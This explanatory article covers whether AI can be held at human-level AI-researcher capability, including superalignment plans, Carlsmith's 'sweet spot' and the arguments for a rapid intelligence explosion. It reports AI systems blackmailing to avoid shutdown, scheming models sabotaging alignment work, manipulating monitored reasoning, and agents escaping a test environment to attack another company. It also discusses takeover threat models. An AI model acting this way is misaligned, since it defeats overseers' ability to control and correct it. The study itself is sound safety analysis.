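# Whether AI development can stop at human-level AI researchers

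## What an autonomous AI researcher is, and what stopping there would mean

An autonomous AI researcher is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can choose research questions, run experiments and draw conclusions without human direction, about as well as a good human researcher. The leading AI companies are trying to build one and have made some progress. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that AI agents at these companies write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

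Suppose a company's newest model does AI research as well as its staff, and the company can run many copies of it. The company can have the copies build the next model, which would probably be better at research than they are and could build the model after that. Or it can leave the model as it is for a time and have the copies work out how to make stronger systems safe before anyone builds them.

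Some plans for surviving advanced AI depend on the company being able to wait in this way. They assume that after the first autonomous AI researchers, and before AI far more competent than any person, there will be a period when AI is good enough to help with safety and people can still control it. People disagree about whether such a period will exist and whether anyone could make it last.

### The milestones

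"About as well as a good human researcher" is too loose a standard for forecasting. The AI Futures Project, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), drew sharper lines, and members of this forecasting group have since reworded some of them. Four matter here, in the order in which the group expects AI to reach them:

- Automated coder: an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This wording comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.
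- Superhuman AI researcher: AI researchers that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use roughly this test.
- Top-expert-dominating AI: AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.
- Superintelligence: AI far more competent than the best humans at virtually all mental work.

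An automated coder differs from a superhuman AI researcher mostly in what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A coder without taste carries out other people's experiments faster. An autonomous AI researcher needs the taste of a good researcher, so it belongs between these two milestones. The 2025 definition of a superhuman AI researcher required the AI to show as much taste as a research staff in which everyone matched the company's top researcher, while using 1% of the company's computing power. The word "superhuman" overstates this requirement, because a company could meet it with AI that never had an idea its top researcher couldn't have had.

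The AI Futures Project counts an AI as top-expert-dominating if it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all of them at once. This assumes the AI is placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

Superintelligence needs a yardstick for "far more competent", and the group took one from the spread of ability among people. The gap between a superintelligence and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. For a narrower milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, the group wrote this out as a formula. Let s be the number of standard deviations by which a researcher stands above the median researcher at the company. Then the AI qualifies when

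s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × [s(top human) − s(median human)].

If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, which is about one researcher in 740, the AI must be 9 above it. Fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach that level, so there is no human against whom to calibrate the scale that far up. The scale defines the term but doesn't measure how hard the level would be to reach. The group also concedes that its model converts AI research ability into ability at everything else only very roughly. An AI could be an outstanding machine-learning researcher and still a poor lawyer, but the company's decision depends on its research ability.

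### Quality, speed and number

AI can exceed people in three ways. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems may "outnumber, outpace, and outperform humans". Outperforming people means thinking better, such as by having ideas or noticing errors that a person would miss. Outpacing them means having the same thoughts sooner. Outnumbering them requires only enough hardware to run the same program many times, without any improvement in thinking.

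An older milestone of the AI Futures Project, the superhuman coder, specified quality, speed and number separately. It meant an AI as productive as a project in which every programmer was as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. Speed and number together multiply the hours of work by 900. The group has since dropped both multipliers from its definition of the superhuman AI researcher, which only has to match the best people.

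Even if the definition of an AI researcher leaves out how many copies can run, a company could still run many of them. Chan and colleagues estimated how many researchers a single company could run if its models reached expert level and cost no more to run than today's. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of words that language models read and write. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allowed for a tenfold error either way, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

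These figures are generous. They assume that the company devotes all of this capacity to research, and a workforce of that size would waste much of its effort. Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers duplicate one another's work, and that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Faster thinking also wouldn't shorten a three-month training run. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the company would still have 200,000 researchers.

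People usually use "human level" to describe the quality of an AI's work. A company that held quality at exactly that level would still have a workforce larger and faster than any human institution's, and the workforce would keep growing as engineers, or the AI itself, found ways to run the same model with less compute. Chan and colleagues expect that once AI does all the research, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, even if efficiency improved no faster than it does now. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that factor. Stopping at human level could therefore mean only that a developer trains no better model, or it could also mean that the developer limits how many copies run, how fast, and on what.

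### Good's argument and the software feedback loop

The worry that AI would not stay at human level predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

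*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) quotes the argument up to this point. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) also includes Good's proviso that all this holds if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. His proviso combines two ideas that are now debated separately. Docility is close to what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI's aims and behaviour what its developers intend. A machine that explains how to control it is doing alignment research, a task that many people would now give to AI of only human ability. The two ideas depend on each other, since advice about control is of little use if it comes from a system that is trying to escape control.

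I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion started with a machine far more capable than people. The modern argument starts with AI that matches people at AI research. However well it does other work, such AI can improve AI, and the improved AI can continue from there. The period when AI is at this level is therefore precarious from the start, because the skill that would make AI useful for safety research would also make it useful for building a successor.

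How the improvement would happen depends on where AI progress comes from. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) divides the sources into compute and software. Compute is the hardware and processing time that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI. In this account, GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2 scaled up with more compute, and it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Software covers nearly everything else: the design of the model, the training algorithm, the choice of data, and the tools used with a finished model. Better software lets developers get more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from less compute.

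A software feedback loop occurs when AI improves AI software and the better AI then improves it faster. Davidson and colleagues compare it with two slower loops, in which AI designs better chips or AI-run robots build more chips. Training a new leading model takes around three months, and adjusting a finished model takes much less. A new chip design has to be manufactured, and replacing the existing stock of chips takes many months. Building new factories takes years. The software loop can therefore start first, and it could run without any new hardware. Forethought argues that the first AI able to do all of AI research might produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even if its supply of compute never grew. Researchers now use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

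A feedback loop in which AI improves AI need not lead to runaway progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, experiments need compute, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training takes time. Economists use a number called the returns to research effort, or r, to assess whether a growing AI workforce can offset the growing difficulty of its work, and so whether the loop speeds up, holds steady or fades.

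### Why AI research may come early

There are several reasons to expect AI to learn AI research before it learns accountancy or most of medicine. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so an AI doesn't need hands to do it. Many of its results are easy to score, such as whether a program runs or whether a model costs less to train, and an AI can learn from thousands of such outcomes. AI companies also have records of how their own researchers work, understand that work better than work in other fields, and can generate more data when they need it. They have a clear motive to automate this research, which Chan and colleagues expect would give a company a major advantage over its rivals.

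The contrast with chip design strengthens the case. Davidson and colleagues note that much of the semiconductor industry's knowledge passes from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies, and that testing a new chip technology means making something physical. Chip production also involves mining, construction and robotics.

The argument is stronger for some parts of AI research than for others. Programming and small experiments can be scored clearly. Decisions about which question deserves a year of a company's effort can't be scored quickly, and people still made those decisions in late 2026. So AI could pass the automated-coder milestone and then remain short of autonomy for a time. It is hard to be confident that this period would be long, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had by then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical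 rate. Lifland and colleagues rely on that estimate.

### Four questions and four positions

Whether AI development can stop at human-level researchers is really four questions, and a person can be hopeful about one and despair of another.

Developers may not be able to aim reliably at human level, because they choose how much compute and data go into a model but learn what it can do mostly after training it. A company that meant to build a good researcher might end up with something better, or with a model that is brilliant at mathematics and unreliable at everything else.

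Simulations by the AI Futures Project produced a wide range of outcomes for the interval between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence if nobody intervened. These ranged from an interval of months to an intelligence explosion that stalled and needed more compute to continue.

A single company could try to prolong this stage by declining to train a successor, but its competitors might still train one. A government or group of governments would have to know what was running in the data centres before it could hold everyone to a limit.

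Whether the interval would be long enough to be useful depends partly on how much research could be done in it. Millions of capable copies might do an enormous amount in three months, or very little if the important experiments each took three months. The copies would also have to spend the time on safety, and people would have to be able to tell whether the work was any good.

Some want to use AI of about human ability to work on alignment before anyone builds anything much stronger, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. Others expect there to be too little time for this, because the software feedback loop would carry AI past human level before the safety research had caught up.

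A third group wants companies and governments to agree to prolong the interval, or to halt before it begins. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder request from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Finally, some sceptics expect progress to slow by itself as ideas become harder to find and hardware runs into physical limits. AI might then remain near human level for years without anyone arranging it.

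## The case for using human-level AI researchers to make later AI safe

OpenAI announced the best-known plan for using the interval in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). A new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would then run it on vast amounts of compute and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, and hoped to solve the core technical problems in that time.

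The plan responded to a weakness in how companies train models to behave. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only while people can judge the answers, and they can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI therefore wanted to align a researcher of about human ability first, in three steps:

1. Train it with a method that still works when tasks get hard to judge. AI systems would help people assess the work of other AI systems, which researchers call scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks that they can't.
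2. Validate the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the team's techniques caught them.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company moved the team's work into its other research groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. That month Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the 20% commitment, and five people familiar with the team's work supported Leike's account. An August article in Fortune (2024) listed further departures, including John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who had written OpenAI's 2022 alignment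 plan with Leike. The team's end is weak evidence about whether the idea could work, because the team never had the resources OpenAI had promised. It is better evidence of how a company under commercial pressure treats such a promise.

OpenAI still wants an automated researcher, though its stated goal now covers AI research in general. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September 2026 the company had built, by its own metrics, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself.

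### Leike's minimal alignment researcher

Leike described the central idea in 2022. In software, a "minimum viable product" is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's equivalent for alignment was an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. People would only have to build this AI, which could then help find a permanent solution that they might not be able to find themselves.

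Leike thought this would be easier than aligning superintelligence directly, because the system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster than they do and try many more ideas in parallel, and people often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, Schulman and Wu, added that the system could be narrow. It would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields and would not need unrestricted internet access. Leike, Schulman and Wu also liked language models as a starting point because they had learned a lot about human values from text and were not, by themselves, agents with goals in the world. This last reason is weaker now that OpenAI's researchers give their models tasks that take an agent hours.

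The plan included the caveat that the least capable model that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. Other researchers disputed the assumption that people can recognise good alignment work. Leike answered that if people can't, they will also fail to recognise good proposals from human colleagues, so the problem isn't specific to AI. Critics replied that AI makes the problem worse, because a model trained to produce proposals that reviewers approve of may learn to be persuasive instead of correct.

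Leike has since moved to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and has become more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike restated the goal as a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. By then Claude wrote almost all of the alignment team's research code and did most of the reading of model transcripts. Simple additions to the training data had cut one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, to essentially zero in tests.

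Leike called this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that today's methods have not yet been tested on it. Leike hopes that alignment researchers can put off that problem. They would understand what a human-level automated researcher was doing, since it would be working in their own field. This works only if the AI stays near human level for as long as they depend on checking it.

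### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written the most detailed defence of the position in a series of essays. *AI for AI safety* (2025) uses a simplified model with one developer and a single scale of capability. The capability frontier, F, is the level of the most capable AI the developer has built. The safety range extends up to S, the highest level at which the developer knows how to make AI safe. To avoid losing control, the developer must keep F ≤ S at every stage on the way to superintelligence.

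The software feedback loop is part of what Carlsmith calls the capability loop, which raises F. Carlsmith proposes driving a second loop, the safety loop, in which developers use AI that is already safe to make stronger AI safe. The AI could do alignment research, which raises S. It could also help people measure how dangerous a model is, or help them hold F back, for example by designing ways to verify an agreement between countries. Outside the AI companies, it could fix software flaws so that an escaped system could break into fewer computers.

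Suppose AI takes over capability research while alignment research still depends on people. Chan and colleagues estimated that one company could run millions of AI researchers. F would then rise as fast as that workforce could raise it, while S would depend on a young field with few experts. Carlsmith expects this to end in disaster unless the alignment problem is easy or people hold capability research back a great deal. If AI progress stayed slow enough, human researchers might have time to do the alignment research themselves, so the claim that they need AI's help depends partly on how quickly AI researchers would make AI more capable.

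In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith discusses Leike's idea under the name "alignment MVP", meaning AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that people lose nothing in principle by aiming for one. If they could work out unaided how to build an aligned superintelligence, they could also build an alignment MVP, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one. They could then use it to do whatever they would have done alone, but faster. People may also be able to build an alignment MVP even if they could never align a superintelligence by themselves.

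This comparison leaves out that the same system could probably do capability research too, which would speed up the loop it is supposed to stay ahead of. Leike acknowledged this risk in 2022 but thought companies would automate machine-learning research at about the same time anyway. If so, an alignment MVP would add little to the danger.

After building an alignment MVP, people could still check its work as it appeared, stepping in only when they found a problem. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the later point at which people no longer contribute to the quality or safety of the research.

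### The sweet spot and the zone after it

Carlsmith calls the best time to do this work the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AI is in the sweet spot when it meets two conditions:

- It is capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get it to do so.
- It has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

The second condition depends on what the AI can do, whatever it wants. Better precautions therefore widen the sweet spot, and AI can help build them. But the sweet spot could end before the interval does, because an AI might become able to take over well before it is superintelligent.

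The strategy is to reach the sweet spot, stay in it as long as possible, and get the AI to do an enormous amount of safety work as well as it can. Carlsmith considers the sweet spot an especially good time to slow down. If governments could agree to only one year's delay, delaying before the sweet spot would give them a year of mostly human research, while delaying during it would give them a year of research by a huge AI workforce. If they delayed after it, they would spend the year among systems that could overthrow them.

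Carlsmith doesn't think this is a decisive reason to delay a slowdown, because slowing down early may not use up the capacity to slow down later. An early slowdown could give governments practice and make later ones easier. Companies that race ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment also give people reason to doubt that they will.

Carlsmith calls the stage past the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people depend on it choosing not to. The danger grows within the zone as takeover becomes easier or requires fewer AIs to cooperate. Carlsmith thinks people can continue using AI for safety work there if they have learned enough about shaping its motives. The main purpose of the time in the sweet spot is to learn this before anyone has to rely on it.

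The sweet spot might not exist, because AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough. But Carlsmith expects any AI that could take over to also be capable of expert alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. If so, useful AI would arrive no later than dangerous AI, though the two could still arrive at almost the same time.

Even if the sweet spot exists, it could be too short. Its duration is roughly the range of capability it covers divided by the speed at which capability advances. If the capability loop made progress ten times faster, a sweet spot that would have lasted two years would last about ten weeks. Only slower progress or better precautions would make it last longer.

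### Telling good alignment research from bad

The three objections Carlsmith considers most fundamental are that people may be unable to judge AI's safety work, that power-seeking AI may sabotage that work, and that any AI able to help may also be able to take over.

An AI's work can be hard to judge even if the AI has no hidden aims. It may appeal to its reviewers' biases, cheat on a test, or produce something that nobody knows how to assess. People can examine the work or the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote and reviewed it. Researchers usually have good reason to think a human colleague was trying to get the right answer, but they have less reason to assume this of an AI.

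The problem is more serious for some kinds of research than others. Much capability research aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text, and is easy to judge. Most science is harder to score, but experiments and mathematics eventually settle many disputes. Carlsmith puts a large part of alignment research in this group and calls it empirical. In one such experiment, researchers trained models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Empirical alignment research has some advantages over biology, since researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed.

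Conceptual alignment research is the part of alignment research that people can't check by experiment or formal proof when they must decide whether to rely on it. They can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes arguments about what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet, and much of the reasoning behind a claim that a new model is safe. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and forecasting the distant future, and notes that people in those fields disagree for a very long time.

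In reply, Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical research first and using it to make the conceptual research easier to judge. Millions of automated experimenters could test oversight methods on questions whose answers are already known. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields reach the same results when working with the model. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. To estimate whether a model stays reliable on problems people can't check, they could train it on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and extrapolate.

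The extrapolation is the weak point, because success on string theory may not carry over to questions such as whether a new kind of AI is safe to build. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic's team spent a good part of 2025 on oversight of hard tasks with no clear measure of success, and made little progress. Leike still expects automation to go far without solving this problem, because much of alignment research now has usable measures of success and decisions that depend on taste take up only a small fraction of the team's time. But that small fraction may include the decisions that matter most. A reader also commented under Leike's post that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

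Commercial pressure should help somewhat, because companies also want AI for tasks that are hard to judge, such as biology and business planning. But Carlsmith warns that they may solve this problem only after AI has become much more powerful. A mistake in the safety case for a dangerous model could also be impossible to undo, unlike mistakes in capability research, which usually result in a failed training run.

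### Sabotage and escape

A scheming AI, meaning one that seeks power and hides this from its overseers, might sabotage alignment research. It could insert flaws into that research while doing honest work on capabilities. It could also withhold good ideas, and inspecting its finished work would not reveal this.

Carlsmith first replies that the earliest AI able to do this research may not scheme. Scheming takes long-term goals, an ability to plan, and an understanding of one's own situation, and an AI may not need all of these to run experiments on another model. Each AI could be given a short task, even if the research as a whole serves a long-term goal. In 2025, Carlsmith also thought existing models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and expected the first automated researchers to resemble them if they came soon.

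If AI does scheme by default, developers might detect the scheming and train it away. One of their main tools is reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This tool has become less dependable since Carlsmith wrote. Kahn quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2026, as writing that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". The newest models can manipulate their written reasoning and complete some complex tasks without writing any out.

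As a last resort, people might get useful work out of AI they suspect of scheming. They would accept only research they could check thoroughly, which in practice means mostly empirical work, and would block every other way for the AI to do harm. Carlsmith calls this very dangerous and would do it only until the research made it possible to rule out scheming. If developers saw this situation coming, Carlsmith would first recommend looking for another plan, such as holding back capability research.

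People who object that useful AI could already take over are denying that the sweet spot exists. The main defence is to limit what the AI can reach, by securing the computers it runs on and watching what it does, but this is hard. In the summer of 2026, according to Kahn, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, over the internet. These agents were far from able to disempower humanity, so the incident doesn't rule out a sweet spot, but a leading company's precautions failed against AI weaker than the plan requires.

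### If AI stayed near human level for years

Some researchers who favour using the interval expect it to last for years, and have argued this in debate with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues against building superintelligence. They note that AI has often taken a long time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them. Chess programs took about 40 years and Go programs about eight. These are weak precedents, since no chess program could do the research needed to improve itself.

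If AI stayed at human level for years, everyone would see what it could do before superintelligence arrived, including governments that now doubt it. Researchers could study real cases of misalignment in AI that was too weak to take over, and test remedies on it. They could also use human-level systems for jobs they wouldn't trust a superintelligence to do, such as guarding against one. One researcher thought that three years of human-level AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

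MIRI's side doubted that three more years would change the conclusion. They thought that people who plan around such a period are too confident about what it would look like, and that each way those people hope to use it is unlikely to work. Both sides accept that AI might stay near human level for some years, so they disagree here about how much work people could do in that time and how well they could trust that work. Experiments with automated alignment researchers now provide some evidence on this.

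### Why the position also calls for restraint

The argument depends in several ways on the interval being long enough. AI must become useful for alignment soon after it becomes useful for capability research, or it will speed up capabilities before it can help with safety. Enough time must then remain for the alignment research, including any experiments that can't be hurried. Companies also have to spend the time and compute on safety, which OpenAI's superalignment team found it couldn't count on. Carlsmith rates these practical problems as extremely serious and offers no clever answer to them. Other premises, such as that people can judge conceptual research or that AI won't scheme, would remain in doubt even if the interval lasted for decades, though a longer interval would give people more chances to test them.

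Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in the tenth essay of the series that the amount of time matters even if AI does all the alignment work. Automated alignment research is therefore not a substitute for slowing down, in Carlsmith's view. Accepting that survival might require a slowdown but refusing to prepare for one amounts to saying that, if it does, "our plan is to die". Carlsmith wants companies and governments to "build the brakes" now, so that they can slow down if the evidence turns bad.

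A company with a lead over its rivals could slow down alone and use the time for safety work, but only until they catch up, which may be soon if everyone is racing. Agreements between countries could provide more time, but Carlsmith worries that they would concentrate power over AI in too few hands. In Carlsmith's own model, holding F back also limits the safety loop. The loop gets stronger as researchers gain access to more capable AI, and a long halt would leave them with the AI they already had.

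Carlsmith therefore disagrees with those who would give up technical safety research to campaign for a halt, and thinks work on making automated alignment researchers safe is worthwhile even if alignment is hard. Pachocki also sees reasons both to move quickly and to slow down. Kahn reports that Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defensive systems. But Pachocki also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, because no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

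## The case that AI would pass human level too quickly

Every plan for using the period when AI is near human level depends on that period lasting a while. Some researchers think it will be too short for anyone to benefit. They have three main arguments, each independent of the others. The first is that human ability is not a natural stopping place for machines. The second is that an AI able to help with alignment could also build its own successor. The third, from the researcher Steven Byrnes, is that a kind of AI nobody has invented yet might need hardly any research to go from obscurity to superintelligence.

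### No ceiling at human level

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI progress to a train and human-level AI to a stop called Humanville Station, where the train "might not pause or even decelerate". In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article from the same year, he expected superintelligence "shortly" after human-level AI.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) has the fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows:

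1. When people have automated a mental task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than people, and on a far larger scale.
2. Human thinking has biological limits. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Larger brains would have needed a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. Evolution also didn't shape the brain for science, as anyone who tries long division in their head can confirm.
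3. Developers don't face these limits. Giving an AI ten times as much computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips.

MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to spend long at the level of the best human scientists and engineers. Its main example is the board game Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games and far surpassed every human player after three days of training.

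These premises make it hard to believe that AI would stop at human level for good, but they don't establish how quickly AI would pass it. Past cases suggest a wide range of speeds. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs overtook human beginners by 1987 and the best human player in 2017, which means they took more than 30 years to cross the human range. Chess programs took about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. AI Impacts (2020) also gives over 30 years for draughts and about 20 for StarCraft, where programs had reached only a high professional level. Image recognition was much quicker, taking three years to go from untrained to trained human level.

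Both accounts of Go are accurate. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander noted that programs took decades to go from beginner to world champion level, but six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion. A count that starts from a beginner is therefore a poor guide to the interval, which starts from a good professional.

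Elo ratings give a rough idea of how quickly game-playing programs improve near the top human level. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points out of eleven. AI Impacts' figures put chess programs at about 800 points in 1957, level with the human record of 2,851 around 2006, and at 3,558 in 2020. They gained about 40 points a year before passing the record and 50 a year afterwards. The ratings come from different lists, so the comparison is loose, but chess programs seem to have passed human level at a fairly steady pace. Go programs improved much faster. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. By the Elo formula, this is a gain of about 360 points in five months, which took chess programs about seven years.

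Bostrom had a reason to expect something closer to Go. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, discusses his argument that Einstein and a village idiot, whom people place at opposite ends of a scale, would be almost next to each other on a scale of all possible minds. A machine improving steadily would therefore soon pass both. Chess is a counterexample, since programs improved steadily and still took half a century to get from beginner to champion. Brundage notes that Bostrom conceded that a slow transition "cannot be excluded".

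The book also has a simple formula for the speed of the transition:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, thought Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance was weak because it relied largely on one-off gains, from spare hardware and the stock of human writing, that developers had probably already used up. A fast transition would then depend on a huge increase in optimization power, which the software feedback loop would provide. MIRI also appeals to this loop. Without the loop, the absence of a ceiling at human level doesn't show that AI would pass that level quickly, so the argument from MIRI and Bostrom is only as strong as the case that r is high enough.

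### The helper as an accelerant

Critics of OpenAI's 2023 plan argued that its first step would bring on the danger it was supposed to prevent. They saw alignment research as general intellectual work that requires designing experiments, writing training code and noticing where an argument fails. An AI with these skills could also do capabilities research, and companies would use it for that because they want better models and can easily measure whether they are getting them. This would start to shorten the time the AI had to help with alignment before AI passed human level.

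Leike had anticipated some of this in his 2022 case for the plan. One reply was that a helper needn't be general. A program that proves theorems would help with some alignment research, and a simple checker could confirm each proof, so nobody would have to trust the program. The critics agreed that such tools would be useful and fairly safe. But they pointed out that a theorem prover isn't a human-level researcher, and that OpenAI was proposing to build a human-level researcher because narrow tools would leave people doing the hardest parts.

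Leike also noted that hardware had driven most past progress, which might limit the effect of faster research. The compute used in AI had doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency had doubled every 16 months. On these figures, hardware supplied about 3.5 doublings a year and research about 0.75. If automated researchers improved efficiency ten times as fast, research would supply 7.5 doublings a year, and the total would rise from about 4 to 11. Leike didn't put much weight on hardware's past share either, partly because someone might discover a much better design for AI.

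A stronger reply is that companies choose what their AI works on. Carlsmith wants them to direct their most advanced AI's labour disproportionately towards safety. If they directed enough of it there, capabilities might advance no faster than now, and the shared skills would do no harm.

Assigning most of the automated researchers to safety might not limit capabilities research enough, however. Suppose that a company could run only 200,000 automated researchers, a hundredth of Chan and colleagues' estimate. If it assigned nine tenths of them to safety, it would still have 20,000 working on capabilities, more than its whole human research staff. The length of the interval depends on the total amount of capabilities research, not its share of the workforce, so a company would have to limit that total or the compute available for capabilities experiments.

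The critics doubted that companies would accept such limits. The company that builds superintelligence first gets most of the profit, but its own people would be a tiny fraction of the victims if the AI killed everyone. Self-interest would therefore lead it to spend far too little on safety, even if its leaders feared the outcome. OpenAI's failure to give its superalignment team the compute it had promised supports this argument, although another company or a government might do better under different pressures.

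### A narrow target

The same critics thought OpenAI would have trouble hitting human level in the first place. An AI below that level would be too weak to help much with alignment, while one above it would be too capable for people to align, and they might not realise that they had overshot. AI abilities are also so uneven that "human level" may not describe any particular system.

OpenAI hoped to move beyond human level in small steps, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. The critics expected mistakes to carry over between generations. For example, if each step had a 95% chance of preserving the intended aims, ten steps would have only about a 60% chance. This assumes that the steps fail independently and that no generation repairs an earlier mistake. OpenAI's plan relied on such repairs, since its first automated researcher had to be aligned only well enough to help improve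 the methods used to align its successors.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI able to solve the alignment of superintelligence would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy" (quoted in a critical reply, *If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine*). If so, there is no level of capability at which an AI could do this work and still be safe to use.

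Carlsmith thinks roughly the converse is true, that any AI able to take over would also be able to do expert alignment research. Both claims could be true, in which case useful AI and dangerous AI would arrive together and Carlsmith's sweet spot wouldn't exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares may be using a different standard for "useful" than Carlsmith. They have in mind an AI that solves the whole alignment problem. Carlsmith would start with experiments that an AI of ordinary professional ability could run, then use the results to make somewhat stronger AI safe. So a human-level AI could be useful by his standard but not by theirs. The disagreement depends on whether alignment research can be divided into pieces that such an AI could handle, or whether some essential part of it needs a mind better than any human's.

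### Byrnes's jump without self-improvement

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would resemble the human brain, reaches the shortest interval of all. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, starts from a view that he thinks fewer than 5% of people in AI safety share. He doesn't expect large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's leading AI, ever to become superintelligent, however much companies improve them. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, for these reasons:

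1. A fairly simple learning method underlies human intelligence, and nobody has discovered it yet. The cortex, the outer part of the brain, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the design of the whole brain fits in a small genome. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets.
2. An AI using this method would have to work things out for itself. LLMs become capable quickly by imitating human writing, and a brain-like AI wouldn't get this head start. It would do nothing impressive until its method worked very well, because LLMs would already be better at everything it could do.
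3. Once it did something that LLMs couldn't, the hard part would be over. Developers could make it far better than people by giving it more artificial neurons, running it faster, or letting many copies pool what they learned.

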